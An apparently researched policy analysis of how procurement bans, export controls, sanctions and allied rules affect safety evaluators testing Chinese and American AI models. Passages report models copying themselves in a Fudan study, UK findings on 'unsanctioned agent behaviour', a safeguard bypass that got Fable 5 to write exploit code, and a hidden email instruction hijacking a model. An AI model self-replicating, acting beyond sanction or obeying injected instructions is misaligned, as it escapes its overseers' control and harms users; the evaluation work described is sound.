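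Lee and colleagues mention no research exception in any of these measures. Texas has a narrow one in its separate law on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Section 620.004 of the Texas Government Code lets public bodies allow use of the app for law enforcement and for developing or carrying out information security measures. A laboratory that looks for security flaws might fit a similar clause in an AI ban, but one that studies political censorship would not.

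### The Texas TikTok case

No court appears to have decided whether a state may keep university researchers from testing a banned AI model. The closest ruling concerns Texas's TikTok ban. Governor Greg Abbott first ordered state agencies to ban the app in 2022, and the legislature made the ban law in 2023. According to Courthouse News, faculty could no longer download TikTok to university devices or open it on personal devices that they also used for university business. The ban affected researchers such as Jacqueline Vickery, who directed research at the University of North Texas's Youth Media Lab.

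On July 13, 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sued over Texas's TikTok ban on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group of academics, journalists and other researchers. According to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott*, the coalition argued that applying the ban to public university faculty violated their First Amendment rights to teach and do research. It wanted Texas to exempt its members until the state gave them a constitutionally adequate way to use TikTok for their work, but it did not ask the court to strike down the whole ban.

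Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case on December 11, 2023, largely because he treated the ban as a rule about government property. State devices and networks are a "nonpublic forum", meaning property that the government has not opened to public debate. The government may restrict speech there if the restriction is reasonable and does not target a point of view. The coalition had wanted the court to treat the ban as a limit on the speech of public employees, which would have required Texas to justify it more fully.

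The ban passed both parts of this test, as the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Texas's Ban on TikTok Use by Government Employees on Government Computers Upheld* show. It applied to all state employees, whatever their opinions. It was reasonable because Texas feared for its data and professors could still use TikTok on personal devices not connected to state networks. Pitman agreed that the ban kept some faculty from using state equipment to study and teach about TikTok, but a restriction of this kind "need not be the most reasonable". Texas could also act without proving that TikTok had misused data.

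Jameel Jaffer, the Knight Institute's executive director, called the decision disappointing in the institute's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Texas TikTok Ban*. The institute now lists the case as concluded and shows only district court filings, which suggests that nobody appealed. Other courts may follow the ruling but do not have to.

Most of Pitman's reasoning would also apply to a ban on DeepSeek. A state could point to its ownership of the equipment, a rule that applies to all employees and a fear about data. The argument about personal devices applies less well. A professor can study TikTok on a private phone, but a large open-weight model needs data-centre chips that few professors own. Renting them would cost the professor money, and if the university paid instead, the rented machine might count as state equipment. Researchers could also argue that running the model on an isolated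 server removes the danger to state data, but Pitman's test would still favour the state, because the restriction only has to be reasonable.

The ruling offers more protection to researchers outside the state system. Pitman contrasted Texas's ban with Montana's, which also applied to private property and which another federal court had temporarily blocked. A state that barred private laboratories from running DeepSeek could not argue that it was only managing its own computers.

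### Conditions on research grants

A federal grant is not a procurement contract, so the DeepSeek order does not apply to a university just because it has a federal grant. Agencies can still attach conditions to grant money. For example, 2 CFR 200.216 bars recipients from spending it on Huawei or ZTE equipment, but that rule covers telecommunications and video surveillance, not AI models.

Other conditions concern a researcher's connections rather than purchases. The National Science Foundation, a major funder of American computer science, plans to restrict ties to blacklisted entities in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. How any such condition affects an evaluator depends on which blacklist it uses and what it counts as a tie.

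The Commerce Department's Entity List differs from the list of Chinese military companies that the Pentagon keeps under Section 1260H of the annual defence act for 2021. In a July 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, told contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for most purposes. A grant condition that relied only on the Pentagon's list could therefore complicate work with Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but not with DeepSeek.

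Downloading publicly available weights creates at most a weak tie to the developer, because the laboratory pays nothing and the developer need not know that the laboratory exists. A paid API account is closer to a business relationship. These conditions are meant to catch ties such as an agreement for early access to a model or a joint paper with the developer's staff. A strict condition would therefore mostly affect tests that need the developer's help. A university's compliance office might still refuse a harmless download, since the university could lose far more from a mistake than one laboratory's research is worth.

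### Evaluators without public money

As of early December 2026, an evaluator that has no public funding or government contract and uses no government network is still not required by any of the bans to delete a model, report a test or ask for permission. The DeepSeek order itself binds only civilian agencies. The contract clause binds companies that do federal work, and grant conditions bind those that accept the grants. The state bans apply to public employees, state contractors on state equipment, and people who use state networks. Export controls and the developer's own terms are separate and can still apply.

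The bans can reach an evaluator that doesn't deal with the government directly. If a software company hires the evaluator to test a chatbot for a federal agency, the subcontract should contain the substance of the federal clause, even if the evaluator sells an ordinary commercial service. If the evaluator borrows a state university's servers for a large test, the state's device ban may apply. Before accepting a job, an evaluator should ask who the final customer is and who owns the machines.

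The federal government can also ban sales to private customers. In 2024, the Commerce Department used separate powers over foreign technology to ban Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, though people who already had the software could legally keep using it. A similar ban on DeepSeek might close its paid API to American evaluators, but they could perhaps still use weights they had already downloaded. The contractor ban that the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended in November 2026 is narrower and would not affect a laboratory that does no federal work.

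## Do US export controls restrict work on Chinese models?

US export controls hardly affect an evaluator who downloads a Chinese model and tests it on American servers. They can restrict what the evaluator sends abroad, such as unpublished test questions for a server in Beijing or a bug report for Z.ai, which is on the Entity List under its former name, Zhipu. Unlike the procurement bans, these controls apply to private laboratories as well as government agencies.

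### What counts as an export

The controls come from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and which cover most goods, software and technical information that are not purely military. Under the first general prohibition, no one may export a controlled item "to another country" without a licence or a licence exception (a standing permission for certain exports). Giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Bringing something into the country does not, and Commerce regulates incoming foreign software under separate powers, such as those it used for the Kaspersky ban.

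The EAR no longer covers information once someone publishes it. The current rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats unclassified technology or software as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The rule has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun, but neither matters much for testing models.

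Open weights on Hugging Face fit this rule fairly easily. Kimi K3 is a slightly harder case because its licence has a clause about large hosts that restricts selling access to the model. Anyone can still download the weights, though, so the better reading is that Moonshot has published them.

The list of controlled items also no longer has an entry for model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration created one, ECCN 4E091, for certain advanced closed-weight models as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. BIS removed the entry on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). Commerce can still act against individual models, as it did against two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

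### Downloading a model and running it in the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) state that someone who downloads phone-jailbreaking software to a computer in the United States and uses it there does not export any software. The same reasoning applies to downloading GLM-5.2 and running it in the United States. Zhipu is on the Entity List, but the list restricts sending things to the company, and CAISI sent it nothing. The evaluator therefore needs neither a licence nor an exception.

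The law is less clear once the evaluator alters the model. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to an estimate in the November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The altered copy is unpublished, and sending it to a colleague in London is an export. The copy probably falls under EAR99, the residual category for items that no specific entry describes. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, but they need one for embargoed countries, most listed companies and uses such as nuclear weapons.

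A model retrained to write attacks is harder to classify. Entry 4D004 covers software "specially designed or modified for the generation" of intrusion software (roughly, software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs). BIS wrote its 2022 guidance on this entry with conventional hacking tools in mind. An evaluator should ask BIS to classify such a model before sending it abroad.

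### Sending test questions to a server in China

An evaluator who uses a Chinese developer's API sends every prompt abroad. Encrypting the connection does not help, because the developer's server has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it. Whether the evaluator needs a licence depends on what the prompts contain and who receives them.

Most prompts contain nothing that requires a licence to send to an unlisted developer such as Moonshot. Published exam questions and open-source code are outside the EAR. BIS excludes exploits, even working ones, and information about the discovery of a vulnerability from its cybersecurity entries. However, entry 4E001.c controls unpublished know-how for developing intrusion software, which a benchmark question could contain if it explains a private technique for building attacks.

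License Exception ACE is the most obvious exception to consider. eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* covers private recipients in China only if they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or subsidiaries of American companies, or if the export serves "vulnerability disclosure" or the response to a hacking incident. A benchmark prompt does not fit, because the developer receives it to answer it, not to fix a flaw. A private evaluator would therefore need a licence to send controlled know-how to Moonshot.

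CAISI may also be able to use License Exception GOV, which allows exports made by or for a US agency without a licence, according to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance. The exception has conditions, and it is uncertain whether BIS would apply it to a prompt that ends up on a Chinese company's server.

The restrictions on Zhipu's API are much tighter. Each entry on the Entity List sets its own licence requirement, and the usual one covers everything subject to the EAR, including less sensitive items. If Zhipu's entry follows the usual pattern, an evaluator needs a licence even to send Zhipu an original programming exercise, because the exercise's unpublished source code is software. A request for a poem contains no technology or software and needs no licence. Many test questions fall between these two cases.

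Licence exception GOV would not help CAISI with Zhipu, because Zhipu is a listed company and the Bureau of Industry and Security bars almost all licence exceptions for listed companies. The few it allows include those that keep civil aircraft safe in India and Pakistan.

An evaluator can at least keep most of the test in the United States. BIS does not treat running a hacking tool from an American server as an export, so the answer key and grading software can stay on the evaluator's machine. Only the prompts and any files the model opens during a task cross the border. Those files are worth checking separately, since a model working as an agent may open a document that nobody expected it to need.

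Self-hosting avoids these problems if the weights are available. Using an American host that keeps prompts on servers in the United States mostly avoids them too.

### Why classified and nuclear questions cannot go to a foreign API

Some evaluators want to test whether a model can supply secret information about nuclear weapons. The test questions may themselves contain secrets, and none of the permissions above would allow an evaluator to send them to a foreign API.

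The rule on published information covers only unclassified material, so a classified document does not become free to export when it leaks. Licence exception ACE covers only particular cybersecurity items. Licence exception GOV and ordinary Commerce licences lift only the EAR's restrictions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) similarly states that BIS determinations about what the EAR cover do not affect any other regulatory programme.

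The other programmes are stricter. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may receive classified information, and a Chinese developer's engineers have neither. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher worked it out. The Energy Department has separate rules for unclassified nuclear technology. The State Department's arms regulations cover military technical data and take precedence over the EAR. Under those regulations, the department's policy is to deny exports to China.

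A set of questions can reveal which steps of a weapon design the government considers difficult, even if each question is harmless on its own and contains no secret facts.

Whether the most sensitive tests are possible therefore depends on how the model was released. Cleared staff can copy an open-weight Chinese model onto a classified network and test it there, but they can do this with an API-only model only if the developer hands over the weights.

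### Reporting a flaw to Zhipu

An evaluator might find that a hidden instruction in an email can hijack Zhipu's newest model. The flaw would be worth fixing, because businesses use the company's models and NIST has identified this one as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

If the developer were not on the Entity List, the evaluator could usually report the flaw freely. BIS defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can resolve it. A researcher can privately send a foreign vendor an exploit for this purpose without permission from BIS. Any accompanying know-how that would otherwise fall under entry 4E001.c is classified as EAR99.

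Sending a controlled tool with the report is harder because the evaluator needs License Exception ACE, which does not cover government recipients in China, even for vulnerability disclosure. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to pass newly found vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. An evaluator who sends Moonshot a controlled tool may therefore have reason to expect that the government will get it.

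Zhipu's place on the Entity List removes much of this freedom, because EAR99 information is still subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security qualified its guidance with the words "Unless a license requirement is triggered for some other reason", and gave the Entity List as an example. If Zhipu's entry covers all items subject to the EAR, the vulnerability-disclosure rule lifts the cybersecurity control on the report but not the Entity List's license requirement. License Exception ACE does not lift that requirement either.

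Whether the evaluator needs a licence to tell Zhipu about a flaw depends on how much detail it shares. The EAR defines "technology" roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and a bare warning that the model follows instructions hidden in emails hardly qualifies. But a script that reproduces the hijack is software, and a proposed change to the model's training looks like development technology, so a cautious evaluator would apply for a licence before sending either.

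The evaluator could also publish the whole report, which would take it outside the EAR and let Zhipu read it along with everyone else. But security researchers normally warn the vendor first, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. Skipping that warning does less harm with an open-weight model than with ordinary software, because Zhipu cannot repair copies already downloaded. An early warning would still let it fix its own API and the next release.

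The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) allowed certain releases to listed companies without a licence during work on technical standards. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities*, this included EAR99 technology, as long as the participants intended to publish the standard. Work with Zhipu on a common method for measuring jailbreaks might have qualified, but a private bug report would not have. The permission was in paragraph (a)(1) of section 744.11, which a later copy from the Bureau marks as "Reserved", so an evaluator would need to check whether the permission still exists elsewhere before relying on it.

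An evaluator who sends a report to an unlisted Zhipu subsidiary so that Zhipu can read it is still exporting to Zhipu. The subsidiary itself does not automatically share its parent's Entity List status for now. A 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until January 10, 2027.

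### Sharing a test suite with a foreign colleague

A laboratory that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or refugees. Ordinary test questions are EAR99 at most, so the laboratory can share them with a colleague of almost any nationality. The rule can restrict the sharing of controlled material, such as unpublished know-how for building attacks.

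The ACE licence exception, as published in the eCFR, lets a Chinese doctoral student at an American university see controlled cybersecurity technology without a licence. The laboratory would need a licence to email the same files to the student's former supervisor in Beijing, unless the supervisor is helping to fix a flaw. ACE excludes nationals of a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and Cuba. It also excludes people who act for the Chinese government, a category that includes "Government operated research institutions". A visitor on leave from a Chinese state laboratory might fall into that category, so the American host would have to check.

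The rules for sharing tests with foreign government evaluators depend on the country. ACE lets CAISI or an American company send controlled cybersecurity tests to UK AISI, because Britain is not in any of the restricted country groups. Israel and Taiwan are in restricted groups, so ACE permits exports to their government bodies only in narrow situations, such as helping a national incident-response team deal with a vulnerability. Just Security recommends including Israeli and Taiwanese evaluators in joint assessments of Chinese models, which could require getting licences for the hacking tests or using only published ones.

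ACE does not cover chemistry or biology. A question with unpublished details of how to make a chemical weapon may come under a different entry, and the laboratory would have to check each colleague's nationality against that entry's rules. Research intended for publication is often outside the EAR, but this exclusion does not cover questions meant to stay secret. DualChem's questions, for example, do not count as published, because Scale AI withheld them.

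A foreign colleague can sometimes run a test without receiving a copy of it. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American server, as long as they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A laboratory could therefore let an Israeli evaluator submit a model for testing and send back only the scores.

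### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a similar view of cloud computing in a 2009 opinion, which let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

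The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of those chips would reach the threshold.

The rule has little effect on evaluation. An American university that runs Kimi K3 on rented chips is buying computing power for itself, not supplying it to Moonshot. The same is true of a British institute that rents chips in Malaysia, although the rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries, which could make computing power there scarcer.

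Chinese developers' APIs are more exposed to the controls. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Without one, they must stop supplying it or risk losing access to future chips. A developer that serves foreign customers from such a data centre might have to slow the service or move it to China. If the service moves, an evaluator whose prompts used to go to Singapore should check again whether it may send them.

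The rule could also affect a Chinese safety institute that wanted to rent several hundred advanced chips abroad. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, but its summary of the rule contains no exemption for safety tests.

### What sanctions over distillation would change

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the chip rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury can also impose financial sanctions, which would restrict evaluators much more than the Entity List does.

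On July 21, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had "distilled" American models, meaning they had trained their own models on the American models' output. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", Bessent told Fox Business, according to MeriTalk. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation from the "large-scale, covert" kind, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too. In November, the House committees were still recommending that the government penalize developers for illicit extraction, which suggests that Treasury had not yet carried out the threat.

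Just Security has proposed several possible lists for these developers, and their consequences for an evaluator differ greatly:

| Listing | Download free weights | Pay for API access | Sign a licence with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's Entity List | Allowed | Payment allowed, but unpublished prompts may need an export licence | Allowed, but sending the developer technical information may need an export licence |
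| Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies | Allowed | Allowed, since the list restricts only trade in the company's securities | Allowed |
| Treasury's blocking list, for "specially designated nationals" | Probably allowed, but untested | Forbidden without Treasury's permission | Forbidden without Treasury's permission |

The blocking list bars Americans from almost all dealings with listed companies and with firms at least half owned by listed parties. This would apply even to private laboratories that the procurement bans don't cover. Even a free API account would probably be forbidden, because the developer would be providing a service under a contract. If Treasury put Moonshot on the list, a large American host could no longer make the separate agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires, and evaluators who depended on that host would lose access.

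Treasury can license exceptions to its sanctions, and many sanctions programmes already permit official US government business, including work by contractors and grant recipients. If Treasury sanctioned a developer, CAISI might therefore keep access to the developer's API while an independent evaluator lost it.

It is unclear whether sanctions on a developer would stop Americans from using its free weights. The emergency-powers law behind most sanctions does not let the president block the import of "informational materials", and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. After sanctioning Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, in 2022, Treasury told Americans that they could still copy its open-source code. Someone who downloads weights from an American website pays the developer nothing and need not contact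 it, but Treasury could argue that accepting the developer's licence counts as dealing with a blocked company. An evaluator who downloaded the weights before the developer was sanctioned would avoid part of that argument, though Treasury might still object to later use under the licence.

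## What can safety institutes outside the United States test?

Safety institutes outside the United States can test any model whose weights they can download, including most of the leading Chinese ones. The best American models are harder to access because nearly all are available only through an API. An institute in London or Seoul needs the developer's consent to test one before release, and twice in 2026 it turned out to need the US government's consent too.

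### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and repair security holes. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. After learning of the finding, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

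The order was a letter in which the Commerce Department told one company that it needed an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two parts of it as new: Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled item, and it treated access through an API as an export, contrary to its long-held view of remote use. One of the powers it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before used these powers to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, so foreign evaluators could not read the rule that had cut off their access.

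Allied governments got no exemption from the ban. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that it covered nationals of allied countries. British officials spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026). Ingham's *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (2026) quotes Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, as saying that the most advanced AI "was cut off for everyone in Britain". The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered access in early June and that the EU lost it within days.

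Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, including their foreign employees. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. CAISI, however, had already tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones Anthropic built during the dispute by June 30.

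Anthropic says the danger was small and reports that every other model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result. If the result is correct, the order kept allied testers away from an American model while a Chinese model that could write the same exploit stayed available.

### UK AISI's access since September

UK AISI had worked with Anthropic's models before. In April 2026 it reported that an early version, Mythos Preview, was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also had access to Mythos 5 at some point, since it later published findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" involving that model.

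Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on September 1 without giving it to UK AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed a Financial Times report that no developer had kept a major model from the institute in this way before, and that comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic gave no reason. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 soon afterwards but did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

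Other developers were still cooperating. A British government spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and called this the policy for "every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The test of GPT-6 Astra fits that policy only if US agencies had already finished testing the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported a second refusal by Anthropic within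 a month, but the other accounts mention only Mythos 5.1.

The administration dropped its request after 17 days. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give Britain early access without upsetting the White House. Narayan was "very confident" that testing would continue but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about that (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

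Only the June order had legal force, so the companies could have refused the September request. But Commerce had shown in June that it could stop a company's two newest models with one letter, and a developer would remember that when the White House made its request. UK AISI could do nothing about either the order or the request, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that changing this would take legislation. Even a British law would not help much with a model that a developer sells only in the United States.

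### Restrictions by country and owner

American developers normally decide who may use their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the places where they offer their APIs, and none of the lists includes mainland China or Hong Kong. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unlisted countries in July 2024. An evaluator in Japan or Britain can open a paid account like any other customer, but one in Beijing cannot.

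In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. A testing firm in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner therefore cannot use Claude, but a Chinese researcher at a British university usually can. The June order was based on a person's nationality rather than a company's ownership.

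An ordinary account is also a poor substitute for the access that UK AISI gets before release. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless security questions, to leave a margin for error. When the filters block a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. An evaluator who ran a hacking benchmark through an ordinary account and ignored those notices would get a score that combined results from both models.

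Heavy testing can also get an account closed. Developers watch for customers who are distilling a model, which means training their own model on its answers. The signs include large numbers of similar prompts, sent automatically and concentrated on difficult skills such as coding. A benchmark run looks much the same, because the evaluator sends hard questions in a fixed format, repeats each one to average out chance, and saves every answer. The two differ in how the answers are used afterwards, which the developer cannot see.

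Testing a model can also generate about as many exchanges as trying to copy it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek. An evaluator who ran the 41 hacking tasks of ExploitBench ten times each would generate 123,000 exchanges if the model needed 300 steps per attempt. Safeguard tests look even more suspicious, because the evaluator tries one jailbreak after another, as an attacker would.

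An evaluator can avoid the misunderstanding by telling the developer in advance, but the developer then knows which account is running the test and could treat it differently. A well-known government institute can probably accept that risk, since it wants the developer's help anyway. The choice is harder for a small laboratory that hoped to test the product as customers get it.

### What Chinese evaluators have published on American models

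Chinese evaluators have tested American models despite these restrictions. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, jointly wrote a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. It sets red lines that no model should cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. In July 2025 the laboratory published a technical report that applied the framework to both American and Chinese models.

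No model in that report crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for doing AI research without human control. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out the same for help with biological and chemical weapons. The hacking result is out of date, given what UK AISI found with Mythos Preview nine months later. Chinese evaluators would have trouble updating it, because Anthropic gives its strongest hacking models only to partners it has approved.

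Concordia AI began publishing regular monitoring reports in November 2025. The first covered about 50 models from 15 developers in China, the United States and Europe, and compared their abilities and safeguards in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. These comparisons are useful because they test American and Chinese models on the same questions, which few Western publications did at the time.

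How such evaluators reach closed American models is less clear. Nobody can download Claude or GPT, so the tests must have gone through an API, and the developers do not offer theirs in mainland China. The evaluators would have needed an account registered abroad, a reseller, or special permission from the developer. The route can affect the results as well as compliance with the developer's terms. A reseller may serve a cheaper model under an expensive one's name, and the evaluator has no copy of the weights to compare. A Chinese report is therefore more credible if it describes how the evaluator got access and gives the exact model version.

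Shanghai AI Laboratory faces a further difficulty because it also trains models. American developers forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so they would have reason to scrutinize a large batch of automated prompts from the laboratory, even if its safety team never shared the answers with the staff who train its models.

Open weights remove these obstacles. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether a Llama model from the American company Meta and a Qwen model from Alibaba could copy themselves to another place on a computer and start the copy running. The researchers needed no account with Meta to test Llama. Llama succeeded in half of the trials and Qwen in 90%. The researchers supplied software that let the models plan and run commands, so the result does not show that either model would copy itself unprompted.

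### Allied bans on Chinese models

Several American allies keep DeepSeek off official computers. Their rules differ in how much room they leave for a test:

| Government | Restriction | Room for testing |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Individual ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in February 2025 | Each block binds the ministry that imposed it, so a separate research institute may be free to test |
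| Taiwan | Public bodies may not use DeepSeek, since early 2025 | Agencies can seek case-by-case approval for a banned product that has no substitute |
| Australia | A February 2025 direction requires agencies to remove DeepSeek products, apps and web services from government systems | An agency would need an exemption from the Department of Home Affairs |
| Czech Republic | The government banned DeepSeek's products in state administration in July 2025 | The underlying security warning leaves out open models that run locally, without contact with DeepSeek's servers |

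The Czech approach suits evaluators best. It targets the actual danger, which the authorities saw mainly as data going to China, so it allows self-hosting without requiring anyone to apply for permission. Taiwan's exception could also work. Officials wrote it for equipment that an agency cannot replace, and a test of DeepSeek meets that condition almost by definition because it cannot use another developer's model.

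Australia's position most resembles that of the United States. Its AI Safety Institute, which began work in 2026, is part of the industry department, and the direction on DeepSeek binds departments. A copy of DeepSeek's weights on the institute's server appears to be a DeepSeek product on a government system. In a direction on Kaspersky's software from the same month, Home Affairs allowed exemptions for national security and regulatory work, and the institute could cite that as a precedent. It is unclear whether the institute has asked for an exemption or tested any Chinese model.

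South Korea and Taiwan have tested banned products, although their intelligence services did the testing. In February 2025 South Korea's National Intelligence Service said that DeepSeek's app collected too much personal data, including keyboard input patterns that could identify users. It also found that DeepSeek gave different answers in different languages. When asked where kimchi came from, it said Korea in Korean and China in Chinese. In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau checked five Chinese chatbot apps, including DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao, against 15 security indicators. It warned that the apps could produce code for attacking networks.

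These were mostly inspections of apps to check whether a product was safe for a Korean or Taiwanese user, which an inspector can do with a phone and an account. They reveal much less about how far the model behind the app would help a skilled attacker. Among institutes outside the United States, only UK AISI has a well-documented record of measuring that for Chinese models. But according to Just Security, UK AISI's publications covered only American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3, which the institute tested jointly with CAISI, was the first Chinese model to get a separate British assessment.

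### The European Commission's power to demand access

The European Union can require providers to give it access to their models for testing. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, such as a large language model. It can do so when a provider's documents do not show whether the provider complies with the Act, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may demand access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint independent experts to run the tests. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

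The AI Office's power to demand access to models under the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The Act covers every provider that places a model on the EU market, whether the company is in San Francisco, Hangzhou or Paris. The AI Office hardly needs this power to test an open-weight Chinese model, since it can download the weights. The power would help more with models available only through an API, or with the filters that a developer runs around its own service.

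The Act, however, covers only models on the European market. A developer that offers a model only to American organisations can argue that it has not placed the model on that market, which would leave the Commission with no clear right to examine it. These are the models that European testers had trouble getting access to in 2026. Mythos 5 might be an exception because Fable 5, which is sold in Europe, runs on the same underlying model. The Commission could demand access to that underlying model and ask for it with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could reply that the safeguards are part of the product it sells in Europe, and no court has settled the question.

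American export controls could also conflict with an Article 92 demand for access. If Commerce repeated its June order, a developer would face a European fine for refusing and American penalties for complying. The Commission could take this into account when setting the fine, but it could not lift the American order.

The Commission does not seem to have used its Article 92 power yet. The European access on record came through negotiation. This includes access to Mythos 5 by ENISA, a separate agency that does not hold the power, which began after Article 92 took effect. The legal threat may still have helped. The Act also encourages the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it makes a formal demand. So far the Commission has had good reasons to prefer talks, because it needs the developer's engineers to explain how to get the best performance out of a model, and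 a company that cooperates under threat of a fine can give only the minimum help.

### European sourcing rules

Europe has no general rule requiring public bodies to use European AI models. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encouraged a "buy European" approach, particularly in the public sector, but a strategy does not bind evaluators. If the preference were binding, applying it to the model under test would make as little sense as applying the American one does.

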